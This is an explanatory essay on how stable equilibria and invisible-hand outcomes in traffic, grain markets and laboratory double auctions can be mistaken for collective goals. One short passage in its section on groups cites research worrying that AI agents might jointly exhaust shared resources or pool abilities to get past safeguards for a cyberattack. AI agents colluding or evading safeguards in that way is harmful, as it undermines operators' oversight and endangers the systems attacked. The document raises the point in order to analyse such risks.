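# Stable equilibria and invisible-hand outcomes mistaken for collective goals

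## Why stability looks like purpose

Many systems settle into one state and return to it when disturbed. Examples include a marble in a bowl, the traffic on two parallel roads and the price of grain in a market town. Drivers create the traffic pattern, and farmers and millers set the price, but none of them has to want the result. Each driver wants a quick trip, and each farmer wants a high price. An *invisible-hand outcome*, named after a phrase of Adam Smith's, is an orderly result of many people's actions that none of them intended. A *collective goal* is an outcome that a group pursues as a whole, as a building crew pursues a finished house. The two can look alike from outside because steady return to one result is also the usual evidence that an animal, a person or a machine has a goal.

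A marble in a bowl is the simplest case. If someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back and forth until friction brings it to rest at the bottom.

Suppose that 4,000 drivers travel each morning from a suburb to a city. The northern road takes 10 minutes when empty and the southern road takes 20, and every 100 cars on a road add a minute to its trip. With 2,500 drivers on the northern road and 1,500 on the southern, both trips take 35 minutes and nobody gets to work sooner by switching. Now suppose a false report of an accident moves 500 drivers from the northern road to the southern. With 2,000 cars on each, the northern trip takes 30 minutes and the southern one 40. Drivers notice the difference, and if a few of them switch each day, the split drifts back to 2,500 and 1,500.

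Grain prices often behave in much the same way. Suppose that at 200 coins a tonne, farmers bring to market just as much grain as millers want to buy. A rumour of shortage lifts the price to 240 for a week, but some grain stays unsold, so sellers cut their prices back towards 200.

### The vocabulary of stable systems

Each of these resting points is an *equilibrium*, a state that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. Among people or programs, this means that none of them would gain by changing behaviour if the others didn't change theirs.

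An equilibrium need not be stable. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl also stays put, but a breath of air can knock it off, and it won't return. An *attractor* is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points. It can also be a set of states, such as the regular swing that the pendulum of a wound clock returns to after a moderate knock. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points from which the system moves to it. For a marble in an upright bowl, the basin is the inside of the bowl up to the rim. On the two roads, every possible split lies in the basin, since even with all 4,000 cars on one road, the other is faster and drivers begin to switch.

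The false report was a *state disturbance*, which moved the system away from its equilibrium without changing the rules or surroundings. A *parameter change* is a lasting change in the rules or surroundings, and it can move the equilibrium itself. If the city lowers the speed limit on the northern road, adding 4 minutes to the trip, drivers settle at 2,300 and 1,700, and both roads take 37 minutes. Someone with only a traffic counter would see 200 cars leave the northern road and stay away, but could not tell whether the old equilibrium had broken down or moved.

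Ecologists make the same distinction. *Alternative stable states in ecology* (Beisner and colleagues, 2003) describes two ways a community of species can move from one stable state to another. If both states are possible under the same conditions, a large enough change in the populations can move the community between them. Otherwise, the parameters that govern the populations, such as birth and death rates, have to change. The paper pictures the community as a ball in a landscape of cups, where a change in the populations moves the ball and a change in the parameters reshapes the landscape.

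| | Marble in a bowl | Two roads | Price of grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Rest at the bottom | 2,500 and 1,500 cars | The price at which farmers bring what millers buy |
| State disturbance | A flick of the finger | A false accident report | A week's rumour of shortage |
| Parameter change | A lasting tilt of the bowl | A new speed limit | A railway that brings in foreign grain |
| Push out of the basin | Over the rim | None exists | A spike steep enough to start hoarding |

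### Persistence and plasticity

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to say what makes a system goal-directed without mentioning minds. They looked for signs in behaviour, two of which are still used. *Persistence* is returning to an outcome after being pushed away from it. *Plasticity* is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different paths.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo. The noise of passing whales draws it off course, but it turns back towards the ship once they have gone. It also finds the ship whether the crew launched it from the south or the west. A student who stops to greet a friend and then walks on to her lecture persists in the same sense, and she would reach the lecture hall from her dormitory or the dining hall. The philosopher Ernest Nagel made the water content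 of mammals' blood a standard biological example. When it rises above or falls below about 90 per cent, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the level is back near 90.

Persistence and plasticity are still used as signs of purpose. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* treats them as the mark of purposive systems, from a cheetah chasing a gazelle to a white blood cell chasing bacteria.

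But the marble has both properties. It returns to the bottom after a flick, and it reaches the bottom from any point on the side of the bowl. Bedau uses this example in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, along with a pendulum that always comes back to rest after gusts of wind disturb it. He also includes the endless swing of a frictionless pendulum, which is a weaker example because a push changes its swing permanently. The ordinary pendulum and the marble are so convincing because friction brings them to rest at the same point each time.

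The marble passes so easily because a state disturbance only moves the system into another state. If the rules have not changed, the system then carries on as if it had started there. So any system that reaches an outcome from every point in a basin will also return to that outcome after any push that leaves it inside the basin. For systems of this kind, persistence follows from plasticity, and both amount to having an attractor with a basin of some size. Positive results for both are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two.

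Lee and McShea come close to the same point when they turn the signs of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity, into measurements. They define persistence as how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal after a perturbation. They then note that the measure doesn't depend on the perturbation, since it captures the tendency to move towards the goal from an arbitrary point. Plasticity depends on how much longer the entity's path is than a straight line to the goal. They tried both measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient. They concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that its two components are partly independent, which is possible because real creatures wander and differ in how efficiently they reach the goal. But they chose systems that everyone already agreed were goal-directed, and they say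 that no score on either measure settles whether a system has a goal.

### The equilibrium problem

Bedau called this difficulty the *equilibrium problem*. Solving it requires a condition for goal-directedness that excludes systems which settle into a state without pursuing anything, such as the marble, but still includes the kidneys and the torpedo.

If the marble counts as goal-directed, then, as Nagel saw, so does nearly every process that restores some equilibrium, and the term becomes too broad to distinguish among them. Calling a market goal-directed would then mean only that its price is stable, which we already knew.

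Bedau also points out that goal-directed systems sometimes malfunction. A thermostat with a faulty sensor might hold a room at 27 degrees when the dial is set to 20. It brings the room back to 27 after someone opens a window, and it reaches 27 from a cold start. If persistence and plasticity were enough for having a goal, 27 degrees would be this thermostat's goal and it would be working perfectly. We could then no longer say that a system was failing at its goal, and ascribing goals would lose much of its point.

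Another proposal is that a stable system has a goal when somebody cares about the state it returns to. Bedau rejects this too, because undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and caring where a marble ends up doesn't give the marble a goal. Whole governments have cared about the price of grain, but their interest didn't give the grain market a goal.

Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, builds on McShea's work and accepts that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, "but just barely". On this view goal-directedness is a matter of degree and rises with a system's capacity to stray from its path and return. The ball looks purposeless mainly because we understand gravity so well. Babcock quotes Nagel's admission that before Newton people might well have counted a pendulum as goal-directed. He also argues that if someone found a law that predicted a microbe's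 search for food almost perfectly, the microbe would seem more mechanical even though its behaviour would be the same.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks a physical explanation alone rules out a goal, but it helps less with markets and roads. If a system is more goal-directed the further it can stray and still return, then a large market that absorbs many kinds of shock should score well above a marble. A scale based on persistence and plasticity can't show whether that high score reflects anything the market pursues, so we still don't know whether the scale measures purpose or only stability.

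Bedau considers half a dozen structural conditions that might distinguish the kidneys from the marble, finds them all inadequate, and finally looks to value instead.

### Optimizing systems

The same difficulty arose, largely independently, in writing about artificial intelligence. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) wanted a definition of optimization that would cover both a computer program solving an equation and a team of people building a house. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, which he too calls the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when perturbed on the way. Flint considers the whole physical system, without first dividing it into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on.

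His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. The program holds a guess *x* and adjusts it to make (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it calculates the slope of that quantity, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts one thousandth of the slope from the guess. If someone overwrites the guess with another number while the program is running, it will still arrive at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

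Flint's claim that the first guess can be any number is not quite right, because some guesses lie outside the attractor's basin. At zero the slope is zero, so the program stops at an equilibrium that is not an attractor. A small negative guess leads to −1.414, a second attractor with its own basin. From a guess above about 22, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the program never settles.

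The definition excludes systems that can stay within limits or come to rest but do not return to a particular state after a disturbance. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest in a different arrangement, so a billiard table has no target in Flint's sense. A satellite that gets a push takes up a new orbit and keeps it. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle but does not bring back a drop that has escaped.

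A displaced marble does return, though, and Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system. The two roads also qualify. There are 4,001 ways to divide 4,000 cars between them, and one of those is the target. All the others lead to it, and a false accident report does not stop the process.

A reviewer in the comments on *The ground of optimization* objected that its definition restates what mathematicians already call an attractor, a close connection Flint had pointed out himself. The reviewer argued that the part about perturbations adds nothing, since a system that remains in its basin keeps its tendency by definition. For disturbances to the system's state, this seems to me exactly right, and it is the same reasoning by which persistence follows from plasticity. But Flint also considers other changes, such as a barrier across the valley, which are not moves within the basin, and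 there the definition may add more than the reviewer allowed.

Flint treats goal-directed agents as one kind of optimizing system. A robot whose task is to move a ball to a certain spot is a goal-directed agent. A tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. It grows towards full size from a seed or a stump, and it recovers when someone saws off a branch.

The reviewer complained that the essay never explains what separates the robot from the tree, and suggested that the difference is learning. Flint does describe two differences. The robot is an identifiable part that does the optimizing, while a tree has no such part. And a tiny change to the robot's memory would send the ball to a different place, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells. But he offers these differences as ways to describe optimizing systems, not as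 a test for goals.

### Why groups are harder than marbles

Hardly anyone thinks a marble wants to be at the bottom of a bowl, but people more easily attribute goals to groups, because a group's members do want things. On the morning after the false accident report, drivers check maps, compare times with colleagues and try leaving earlier. An observer correctly sees people searching for something and correcting their mistakes. But each driver is looking for a shorter trip, and most of them have never heard of a split of 2,500 to 1,500 and would not care about it.

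The easiest argument against the marble's having a goal is that gravity and friction are enough to explain its motion. This argument doesn't carry over to traffic that returns to equilibrium, because any explanation has to mention what drivers want, whether or not the traffic as a whole has a goal. The presence of goals in the explanation therefore can't settle whether the traffic has one, and we have to ask whose goals they are and what they are goals *for*.

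We also can't simply deny that groups have goals. Flint imagines a crew of builders sealed in a chamber with materials, a blueprint and suitable incentives. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it the next day. The grain market also returns to its price of 200 coins a tonne after a disturbance, yet most people would say that the crew is trying to build the house and that the market is not trying to reach that price. A shared desire for the house may not explain the difference, because the house can still go up when a bricklayer cares only about wages, much as a farmer cares only about the takings.

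Disagreement among the members also doesn't settle whether a price of 200 is a collective goal. Farmers would like a higher price and millers a lower one, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) includes a market of buyers and sellers among its examples of groups that might intuitively count as a single agent even though their members' objectives differ.

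### Two ways to be wrong

Jørgensen and colleagues are concerned that many simple AI systems, each harmless alone, might inadvertently form a collective agent with abilities and goals that none of them has separately. They mention AI agents that compete for a shared resource and quickly exhaust it, and agents that pool their abilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. They ascribe agency to a group when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour.

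Agents can overuse a shared resource without having a collective goal. Each takes a little more because the others are doing so, and the resource runs out although no agent or group was trying to use it up. An investigator who thinks the agents share a goal will look for a plan or a ringleader, and may replace the agents one at a time, only to find that the new ones behave the same way. A quota or a price on use would be more likely to prevent overuse, because it changes the equilibrium.

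The opposite mistake is to treat a group that does pursue a shared goal as if its behavior were only an equilibrium, like a traffic pattern. The operator changes a rule and expects the agents to settle into a new, harmless equilibrium. But if the group is pursuing the old outcome, its members may look for another way to reach it, and the operator will have mistaken a temporary lull for a solution.

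## How a market price settles without anyone aiming at it

At 200 coins a tonne, a 100-kilogram sack of grain sells for 20 coins. Suppose that at a price of *p* coins a sack, millers want to buy 100 − 2*p* sacks each market day and farmers want to sell 3*p*. As the price rises, millers want less grain and farmers bring more. The market is in equilibrium when the two amounts are equal, so 100 − 2*p* = 3*p*, which gives a price of 20 coins and a trade of 60 sacks.

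At any other price, some buyers or sellers can't trade as much as they want. *Excess demand* is the amount buyers want minus the amount sellers offer, which here is 100 − 5*p*. When it is positive, some millers can't get grain, so they offer more next time. When it is negative, farmers have grain left over and ask for less. In the simplest model of this process, the price changes in proportion to excess demand. Suppose that from one market day to the next, it changes by a tenth of a coin for each sack of excess demand.

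If a rumour pushes the price to 25, millers want 50 sacks, farmers bring 75, and the 25 unsold sacks bring the price down by 2.5 coins. On the next market day only 12.5 sacks stay unsold, so the price falls by half as much. The distance from 20 keeps halving, as it also does when the price starts below 20. If the price adjusts continuously, its path from a starting price *p*₀ is 20 + (*p*₀ − 20)*e*^(−5*kt*), where *t* is time and *k* sets the speed of adjustment. For any *p*₀ up to 50, the second term shrinks towards zero. Above 50 coins millers want no grain and the formula no longer applies, but the price still falls because farmers can't sell anything. Every possible price therefore lies in the basin of attraction.

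A parameter change, by contrast, moves the equilibrium price. Suppose a new mill opens and demand rises to 150 − 2*p*. At 20 coins, millers now want 110 sacks but farmers still bring 60, so the price climbs until it reaches 30, where 90 sacks change hands.

| Market day | Price starts at 10 | Rumour lifts price to 25 | New mill opens, price starts at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 25.00 | 20.00 |
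| 2 | 15.00 | 22.50 | 25.00 |
| 3 | 17.50 | 21.25 | 27.50 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 20.63 | 28.75 |
| Price settles at | 20 | 20 | 30 |

A price of 25 falls after the rumour and rises after the mill opens. In both cases it responds only to excess demand on the day, and its earlier level of 20 has no influence. A working thermostat set to 20 degrees, by contrast, responds to a lasting change such as winter by running the furnace for longer, so the room stays at 20. The farmers and millers do nothing similar to hold the price of grain at 20 coins after the new mill opens. Somebody would have to offset the extra demand, for instance by selling 50 sacks from a public granary every market day.

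This rules out 20 coins as the market's goal, but someone could reply that the market was aiming to match purchases and sales all along, which it does at 30 as well as at 20. This reply is hard to refute because it has almost no content. In this model, an equilibrium is a price at which purchases match sales, so every market that settles would have this goal automatically.

### The missing auctioneer

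The rule that the price rises with excess demand does not specify who raises it. The nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras imagined a process he called *tâtonnement*, French for groping. In the usual telling, an auctioneer calls out a price, adds up how much everyone would buy and sell at that price, and calls a new one if the totals differ. Nobody trades until the totals match. If the grain market had such an auctioneer, somebody would be aiming at the equilibrium.

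Real markets seldom have an auctioneer. In *The importance of structural rationality*, the economist Shyam Sunder (2023) calls the auction a fiction that economics teachers use as a stand-in for the process of reaching equilibrium. He adds that it is odd to assume an all-knowing central planner in a theory of the invisible hand. We need to explain how separate bargains lead to a common price without an auctioneer.

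Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a merchant who seeks only his own gain may promote the wealth of the whole country, as if an invisible hand led him to an end he did not intend. Adam Ferguson had already described institutions in 1767 that result from human action but not from human design. Philosophers later called accounts of how such results come about *invisible-hand explanations*.

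The philosopher Robert Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, describes two processes that can produce an outcome nobody aimed at. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its local conditions and so changes the conditions of its neighbours, until the adjustments add up to a pattern. A farmer who cuts his price to sell his last sacks makes it harder for the farmer at the next stall to ask for more. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever fails to fit. A farmer who keeps asking for 40 coins sells nothing and gives up farming, so the remaining farmers ask for less even if none of them changes his price.

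Nozick calls the opposite case a *hidden-hand explanation*, which attributes seemingly accidental or unrelated events to somebody's design. If the farmers met at an inn each week and agreed to ask for 20 coins, their steady price would have a hidden-hand explanation. Conspiracy theories are of this type, and some are true.

People can also start to maintain on purpose a pattern that arose without anyone intending it. Nozick sketches how a ruling class might form because wealthy parents choose the same schools for their children, the children marry each other, and company directors recruit people whose manners they recognise. Nobody has to intend this, but once the class exists, its members may work together to preserve it. So even a complete history of how a price first settled at 20 would not rule out that the farmers have since agreed to keep it there.

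### Two kinds of invisible hand

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit divided invisible-hand explanations into two kinds in 1978. An *aggregate* explanation shows how the separate acts of many people add up to the pattern. A *functional-evolutionary* explanation shows why a pattern survives once it exists, by appealing to something like natural selection among institutions. One explanation of this second kind is that the rain ceremonies of the Hopi have lasted because they bring scattered members of the group together, which helps unify the society.

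The fullest example of an aggregate explanation in Curren's *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (1987) is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. The model places 35 white and 35 black residents at random along a row of 70 houses. Each resident wants only to avoid being in a racial minority within the stretch made up of their own house and the four houses on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this condition. After two rounds of moves, everyone is content and the row has divided into six segregated clusters that nobody intended.

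Curren objects that explaining how a pattern arose doesn't yet explain why it lasts. He wants a separate explanation for that, like an engineer's description of how the parts of an engine keep one another running. In the grain market, one explanation covers both, because the rule that takes the price to 20 also returns it there. A social pattern would need separate explanations if whatever produced it no longer exists.

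Both accounts usually require that nobody foresaw or intended the outcome, which is too strict. As Curren points out, traders may correctly foresee the price of beets and may even try to bring it about. This makes no difference to the explanation if they lack the power to move the price. He proposes requiring only that no person or group has the foresight, the effort and the power together.

Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, drops the condition altogether. She allows people to act to bring about the outcome, as long as they see it as the sum of what each does alone and not as something they do together. She takes an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which business graduates have learned that the best way to help humanity is to be selfish. Each sets out to help humanity by getting rich. They know they share this aim, but they are not acting jointly.

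Tieffenbach's condition is the more useful one for telling a collective goal from an equilibrium. Even if every farmer and miller in the town privately hoped that grain would cost 20 coins, that hope alone would not make their bargaining a common project. Private hopes are a poor guide to what a group is pursuing, as is the bricklayer's indifference to the finished house.

### Institutions that somebody designed

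Markets in the West mostly grew bit by bit, but Nozick raises the harder case of markets that governments created because they expected them to produce a certain pattern. The traders still pursue their own affairs, and the pattern, Nozick writes, is "invisible to those within the institution but not to its designers". We can call the result a *designed equilibrium*, one whose rules somebody set so that self-interested behaviour would produce a chosen outcome.

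His own suggestion for such an institution is a chain of help. The government gives poor families vouchers for hours of teaching, advice or other help. Whoever provides the help receives the vouchers and can spend them on help from someone else. A plumber who gives a free lesson may be thinking only of the piano lessons he can now get for his daughter. The government's goal is for help to spread through society, but the plumber and his pupils need not share it.

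An observer who records only prices or vouchers can't tell whether they result from a designed equilibrium, one that arose without design, or an agreement. In *What's Wrong with Invisible-Hand Explanations?*, David Hull (1997) considered the character of the mechanism the most important issue for such explanations. To identify the mechanism in the grain market, we would have to look at who can change the price, what they know and how they respond to one another.

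### Hayek on ends

In *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek contrasted two ways order comes about. In an *organization*, someone arranges the parts according to a plan. In a *spontaneous order*, each part follows rules in responding to its own surroundings, and a pattern forms that nobody arranged. Hayek compared this to iron filings on a sheet of paper above a magnet. We can predict the general shape they will form but not where each one will lie.

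In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek (2002) reserved the word "economy" for organizations such as households and firms, in which somebody uses resources to serve a single ranking of ends. A family short of money, for example, can decide that bread comes before a new coat. A market has no such ranking. It serves the various and often opposed ends of everyone who trades in it, and in Hayek's view it "cannot legitimately be said to have definite objectives". He proposed calling it a *catallaxy*, from a Greek verb for exchanging.

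A market therefore does not ensure that more important needs are met first, which Hayek admits is a major reason why people rebel against markets. At a price of 20 coins a sack, a brewer who will pay 25 gets his grain, and a hungry family that can pay only 15 goes without. This would be a bad mistake if the market were pursuing the town's welfare, but on Hayek's account it isn't one, because there is no common ranking of needs for the market to follow.

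Hayek's argument works well against anyone who treats a national economy as one big household, but it is weaker against the idea that a market has a single simple goal. A thermostat has only one target, so it has no ranking of ends, yet many people would say its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. The lack of a ranking therefore can't by itself show that a system has no end.

Hayek also doubted that anyone could usefully test how well markets work. He argued that competition serves to discover facts that nobody knows beforehand, so an observer can't compare the market's result with the right answer. An experimenter could know all the facts in advance by creating an artificial market, as another economist had already done, but Hayek thought this would probably not be worthwhile.

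### Double auctions in the laboratory

*Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2004) describes a session from Vernon Smith's market experiments, published in 1962, in which eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit of an imaginary good. Smith told each buyer what a unit was worth to them and each seller what a unit would cost them. A buyer's profit was this value minus the price, and a seller's was the price minus the cost. No trader knew anyone else's figure, but Smith knew them all and could calculate that six units should change hands at a price of $2.00.

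The participants traded in a *double auction*, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and anyone can accept an offer from the other side. In the first trading period, the first two units sold for $1.70 and $1.80. There were five trades, one fewer than predicted, all below $2.00. Smith then restored everyone's values and costs and ran four more periods, in which prices and quantities moved steadily closer to the predicted ones.

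Other researchers have repeated the result many times, even with three to five traders on each side. The rules of trade made a large difference. In an earlier experiment by Edward Chamberlin, buyers and sellers met at random and haggled in private. Gjerstad and Shachat report in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that Chamberlin's prices were volatile and his traders captured only a fraction of the possible gains. Smith's main change was to make bids, asks and sales public.

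No trader in Smith's market was trying to reach $2.00 or had enough information to work it out. But each was trying to make money, and it was natural to suppose that this drove the price to equilibrium. Sunder supposed so until he taught a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. His students first traded with one another by keyboard, and prices soon settled near the predicted range of $82 to $86. The students then wrote trading programs. These had little in common, but their prices also settled in that range, though with more fluctuation.

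The students wanted to compete against a program by their teacher, so Sunder and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line program and filled the market with twelve copies, six buyers and six sellers. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and did not try to increase their profits. Prices still came close to equilibrium, and the programs captured nearly all the possible gains. Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a programming error and spent months looking for it.

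Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared three kinds of trader. Some programs bid at random up to a $200 ceiling, so they often traded at a loss. Others bid at random within what the paper calls a budget limit, which kept them from buying above their value or selling below their cost. The third group was human. Duffy reports each group's total profit as a share of the largest total that any set of trades could have produced.

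| Traders | Limit on bids and asks | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | None below $200 | 78.3% |
| Random programs | No trade at a loss | 98.7% |
| People | Their own judgement | 97.6% |

### Why random bids do so well

*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) uses a smaller market that shows how this happens. Buyers value a unit at 140, 125, 110, 95, 80, 65 and 50, while sellers have costs of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. At an equilibrium price between 55 and 60, six units change hands.

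Buyers who value the good highly tend to trade first even when they bid at random, because they draw their bids from a wider range. The buyer with a value of 140 bids more than 60 about 57 per cent of the time, while the buyer with a value of 65 does so about 8 per cent of the time. Sellers with low costs tend to sell early for the same reason. If the trades happen exactly in order, the first pair could trade at any price from 30 to 140, but the last pair has a value of 65 and a cost of 55, so its price must fall between those two numbers. Prices close in on the equilibrium because the traders who could trade far from it have already left.

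The share of the gains is also high because the total depends on who trades, not on the price. When the buyer with a value of 140 trades with the seller whose cost is 30, they gain 110 between them, and the price only decides how they divide it. The largest possible total in this market is 360. If the buyer with a value of 50 happens to trade in place of the one with a value of 65, the total falls by 15, or about 4 per cent. Most of the mistakes that random traders make reduce the total by about this much.

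Gode and Sunder programmed the traders in this experiment and knew that they had neither skill nor a desire for profit, yet the traders captured 98.7 per cent of the possible gains. An observer who saw only that result would naturally credit the traders with both, and might go on to credit the market with a desire for efficiency. A nearly optimal result is therefore weak evidence that the members of a group have a purpose, and even weaker evidence that the group as a whole has one.

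### Objections to the random traders

Gjerstad and Shachat reject the name "budget limit". A budget stops a buyer from spending money she doesn't have. A miller who carries 200 coins can afford to bid 100 for a sack worth only 25 to her, but her own good sense stops her. Market officials could not enforce such a limit, because they would have to know what each sack was worth to each buyer. The limit is a minimal form of rationality in the traders, and Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the traders' behaviour, together with the market's rules, produces the high gains.

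They seem to be right about where the limit belongs. Sunder nearly concedes this in his later account, where he describes the limit as a very weak kind of individual rationality. But a rule against losses is much weaker than a wish for profit. The random buyer with a value of 140 is as likely to bid 139 as to bid 1. If the rule counts as a purpose, it is a very minimal one and has nothing to do with reaching an equilibrium.

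Their second objection is that the random traders' prices do not converge at all. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people. They ask us to imagine a wheat exchange where the first contract sells for $624, the next for $371 and a later one for $736. The last contract of the day sells for $514, near the equilibrium, but prices swing widely again the next morning.

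If random prices close in only because eager traders leave, they should stop doing so when nobody leaves. Brewer and colleagues tested this in markets where the computer immediately passed each used value or cost to another trader, so supply and demand never shrank. Sixteen students traded for two to three hours without knowing this. In the first market, the price averaged 81.2 over the first 100 trades and 63.4 over the last 93, while its variance fell from 85.5 to 6.5. When the experimenters changed the values and costs without announcing it, the students' prices moved towards the new equilibrium. Prices set by random programs in the same markets varied as widely at the end as at the beginning.

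When a random trading program pays an unusually high price, the next price will probably be lower, but only because the programs draw again without responding to the last price. The students did respond to earlier prices, which let them home in on a price and follow it when it moved. On a chart with few trades, the two kinds of return to equilibrium could look much the same.

Other critics found that the result depends on details. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical. After each sale, Gode and Sunder's market cancelled all other offers, and the programs drew new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that without these new draws, refusing to trade at a loss is no longer enough for the double auction to capture the available gains.

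These criticisms do not weaken the case against a collective goal. Traders may need to learn from past prices before a market settles firmly, but they can use what they learn solely for their own profit. Gjerstad and Shachat describe a program that uses recent trades to estimate how likely a seller's asking price is to find a buyer, and asks the price with the highest expected profit. The program for buyers works the same way. With such programs on both sides, the standard deviation was 1.74, almost the same as for people. The programs do not calculate the equilibrium price or try to reach it.

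The random traders also provide a baseline for markets in which language models trade. If the models capture nearly all the possible gains, we learn little about how well they understand the market, since random traders can do about as well. The design of Brewer and colleagues is more demanding, because a trader who ignores past prices fails it. But a language model that passed would show only that it adapts to prices. We would need other evidence to learn whether several models were acting together.

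### Prices that never settle

Markets do not always reach equilibrium, even when traders act purposefully. Duffy describes laboratory markets for an asset that pays dividends for a fixed number of periods, so its value falls steadily. Inexperienced people typically trade below this value at first, then bid the price far above it before it crashes. Duffy and a colleague reproduced these bubbles with slightly modified random traders, whose offers leaned towards the previous period's average price and who became less likely to buy as time went on. This suggests that traders with hardly any purposes can produce a bubble as well as a steady price.

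Even the grain market can fail to settle if prices react too strongly. If the price moves by half a coin instead of a tenth of a coin for each sack of excess demand, it drops from 25 to 12.5, then jumps to 31.25, and the swings keep widening. The equilibrium is still 20, but it is no longer an attractor.

Slower adjustment fixes that problem, but not one that the economist Herbert Scarf discovered in 1960. In his example, three households each own one unit of a different good, and each wants equal amounts of its own good and one other. The owner of grain wants cheese, the owner of cheese wants wine, and the owner of wine wants grain. An auctioneer like the one Walras imagined smoothly raises the price of any good in excess demand and lowers the price of any good left over. If all three goods cost the same, every household sells half of what it owns and the market is in equilibrium.

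Suppose instead that grain costs 2 coins and the other goods 1 coin each. The grain owner can afford two thirds of a unit each of grain and cheese. The cheese owner can afford half a unit each of cheese and wine, and the wine owner a third of a unit each of wine and grain. Demand for grain is exactly one unit, which equals the supply. But the households want seven sixths of a unit of cheese and only five sixths of a unit of wine, so cheese becomes more expensive and wine cheaper. Eventually cheese costs 2 coins and the others 1 coin each. Then wine becomes the most expensive good, then grain again, and the prices cycle forever.

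The three prices never settle because, throughout the cycle, their squares add up to 6 and their product stays at 2. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would have a product of about 2.83, so the prices never become equal.

Nobody in Scarf's example behaves strategically, although Sunder presents the result as one about strategic behaviour. Each household takes prices as given and asks for the best bundle it can afford. The auctioneer tries to balance the market, but prices keep cycling. A push generally moves them to a wider or narrower cycle, where they stay, much as a push permanently changes the swing of a frictionless pendulum.

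## How traffic minimises a quantity no driver cares about

In Scarf's example, prices circle forever. They couldn't if every change lowered some quantity that depends only on the prices, because a quantity that keeps falling never returns to an earlier value. The standard model of road traffic does have a quantity like this, which falls whenever a driver switches to a quicker route and reaches its minimum when nobody can save time by switching. This quantity differs from the time drivers spend on the road, although the two often fall together.

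John Glen Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952) gave the standard definition of equilibrium on a road network. In a *Wardrop equilibrium*, all the routes drivers use between the same two places take equally long, and no unused route would be quicker. The split of 2,500 cars on the northern road and 1,500 on the southern meets this condition, since both trips take 35 minutes.

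Wardrop also stated a second criterion, under which the average journey is as short as possible. In *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004) associate it with a central controller who assigns drivers to routes. Such a controller would send 2,250 cars along the northern road and 1,750 along the southern one. The trips would take 32.5 and 37.5 minutes, and the drivers would spend 138,750 minutes travelling in total, compared with 140,000 at the equilibrium. Without the controller, this split wouldn't last, because anyone on the southern road could save almost 5 minutes by switching. According to *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, traffic in real cities is probably closer to Wardrop's first criterion than to his second.

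### The Beckmann function

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, found a quantity whose minimum is the Wardrop equilibrium. To calculate it for one road, imagine the cars joining the road one at a time. As each car joins, write down how long the trip takes with that many cars, and ignore the cars still to come. On the northern road the entry for the 100th car is 11 minutes and the entry for the 2,500th is 35. The *Beckmann function* is the sum of all these entries on all the roads. If we treat traffic as a smooth flow, the sum for each road becomes an integral:

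*B* = Σ ∫₀^*f* *t*(*x*) d*x*

Here *f* is the number of cars on a road, *t*(*x*) is the trip time when *x* cars use it, and Σ sums over the roads. The northern road contributes 10*f* + *f*²/200 and the southern road 20*f* + *f*²/200. Adding up the entries gives a total exactly 20 higher than the integral however the drivers split between these two roads, so both totals fall by the same amount when a driver switches.

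Total travel time counts every car at the travel time reached once the last car has joined. With 2,500 cars on the northern road, each trip takes 35 minutes, so the total is 87,500 minutes. The road contributes only 56,250 to the Beckmann function, because the function counts each car at the travel time when it joined, and most cars joined when the road was emptier.

Suppose the false accident report has left 2,000 cars on each road, and one driver moves back from the southern road to the northern.

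1. Her trip on the southern road took 40 minutes. When she leaves, the road has one car fewer, so its last entry, 40, disappears.
2. She becomes the 2,001st car on the northern road, which adds an entry of 30.01.
3. The function falls by 9.99, which is exactly the number of minutes she saves.

None of the other entries changes. When a driver switches routes, the function therefore rises or falls by the change in that driver's travel time. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) expresses this in calculus, with the function's slope along any route equal to that route's travel time. At the minimum, moving a little traffic from one route to another can't lower the function, so no driver can save time by switching.

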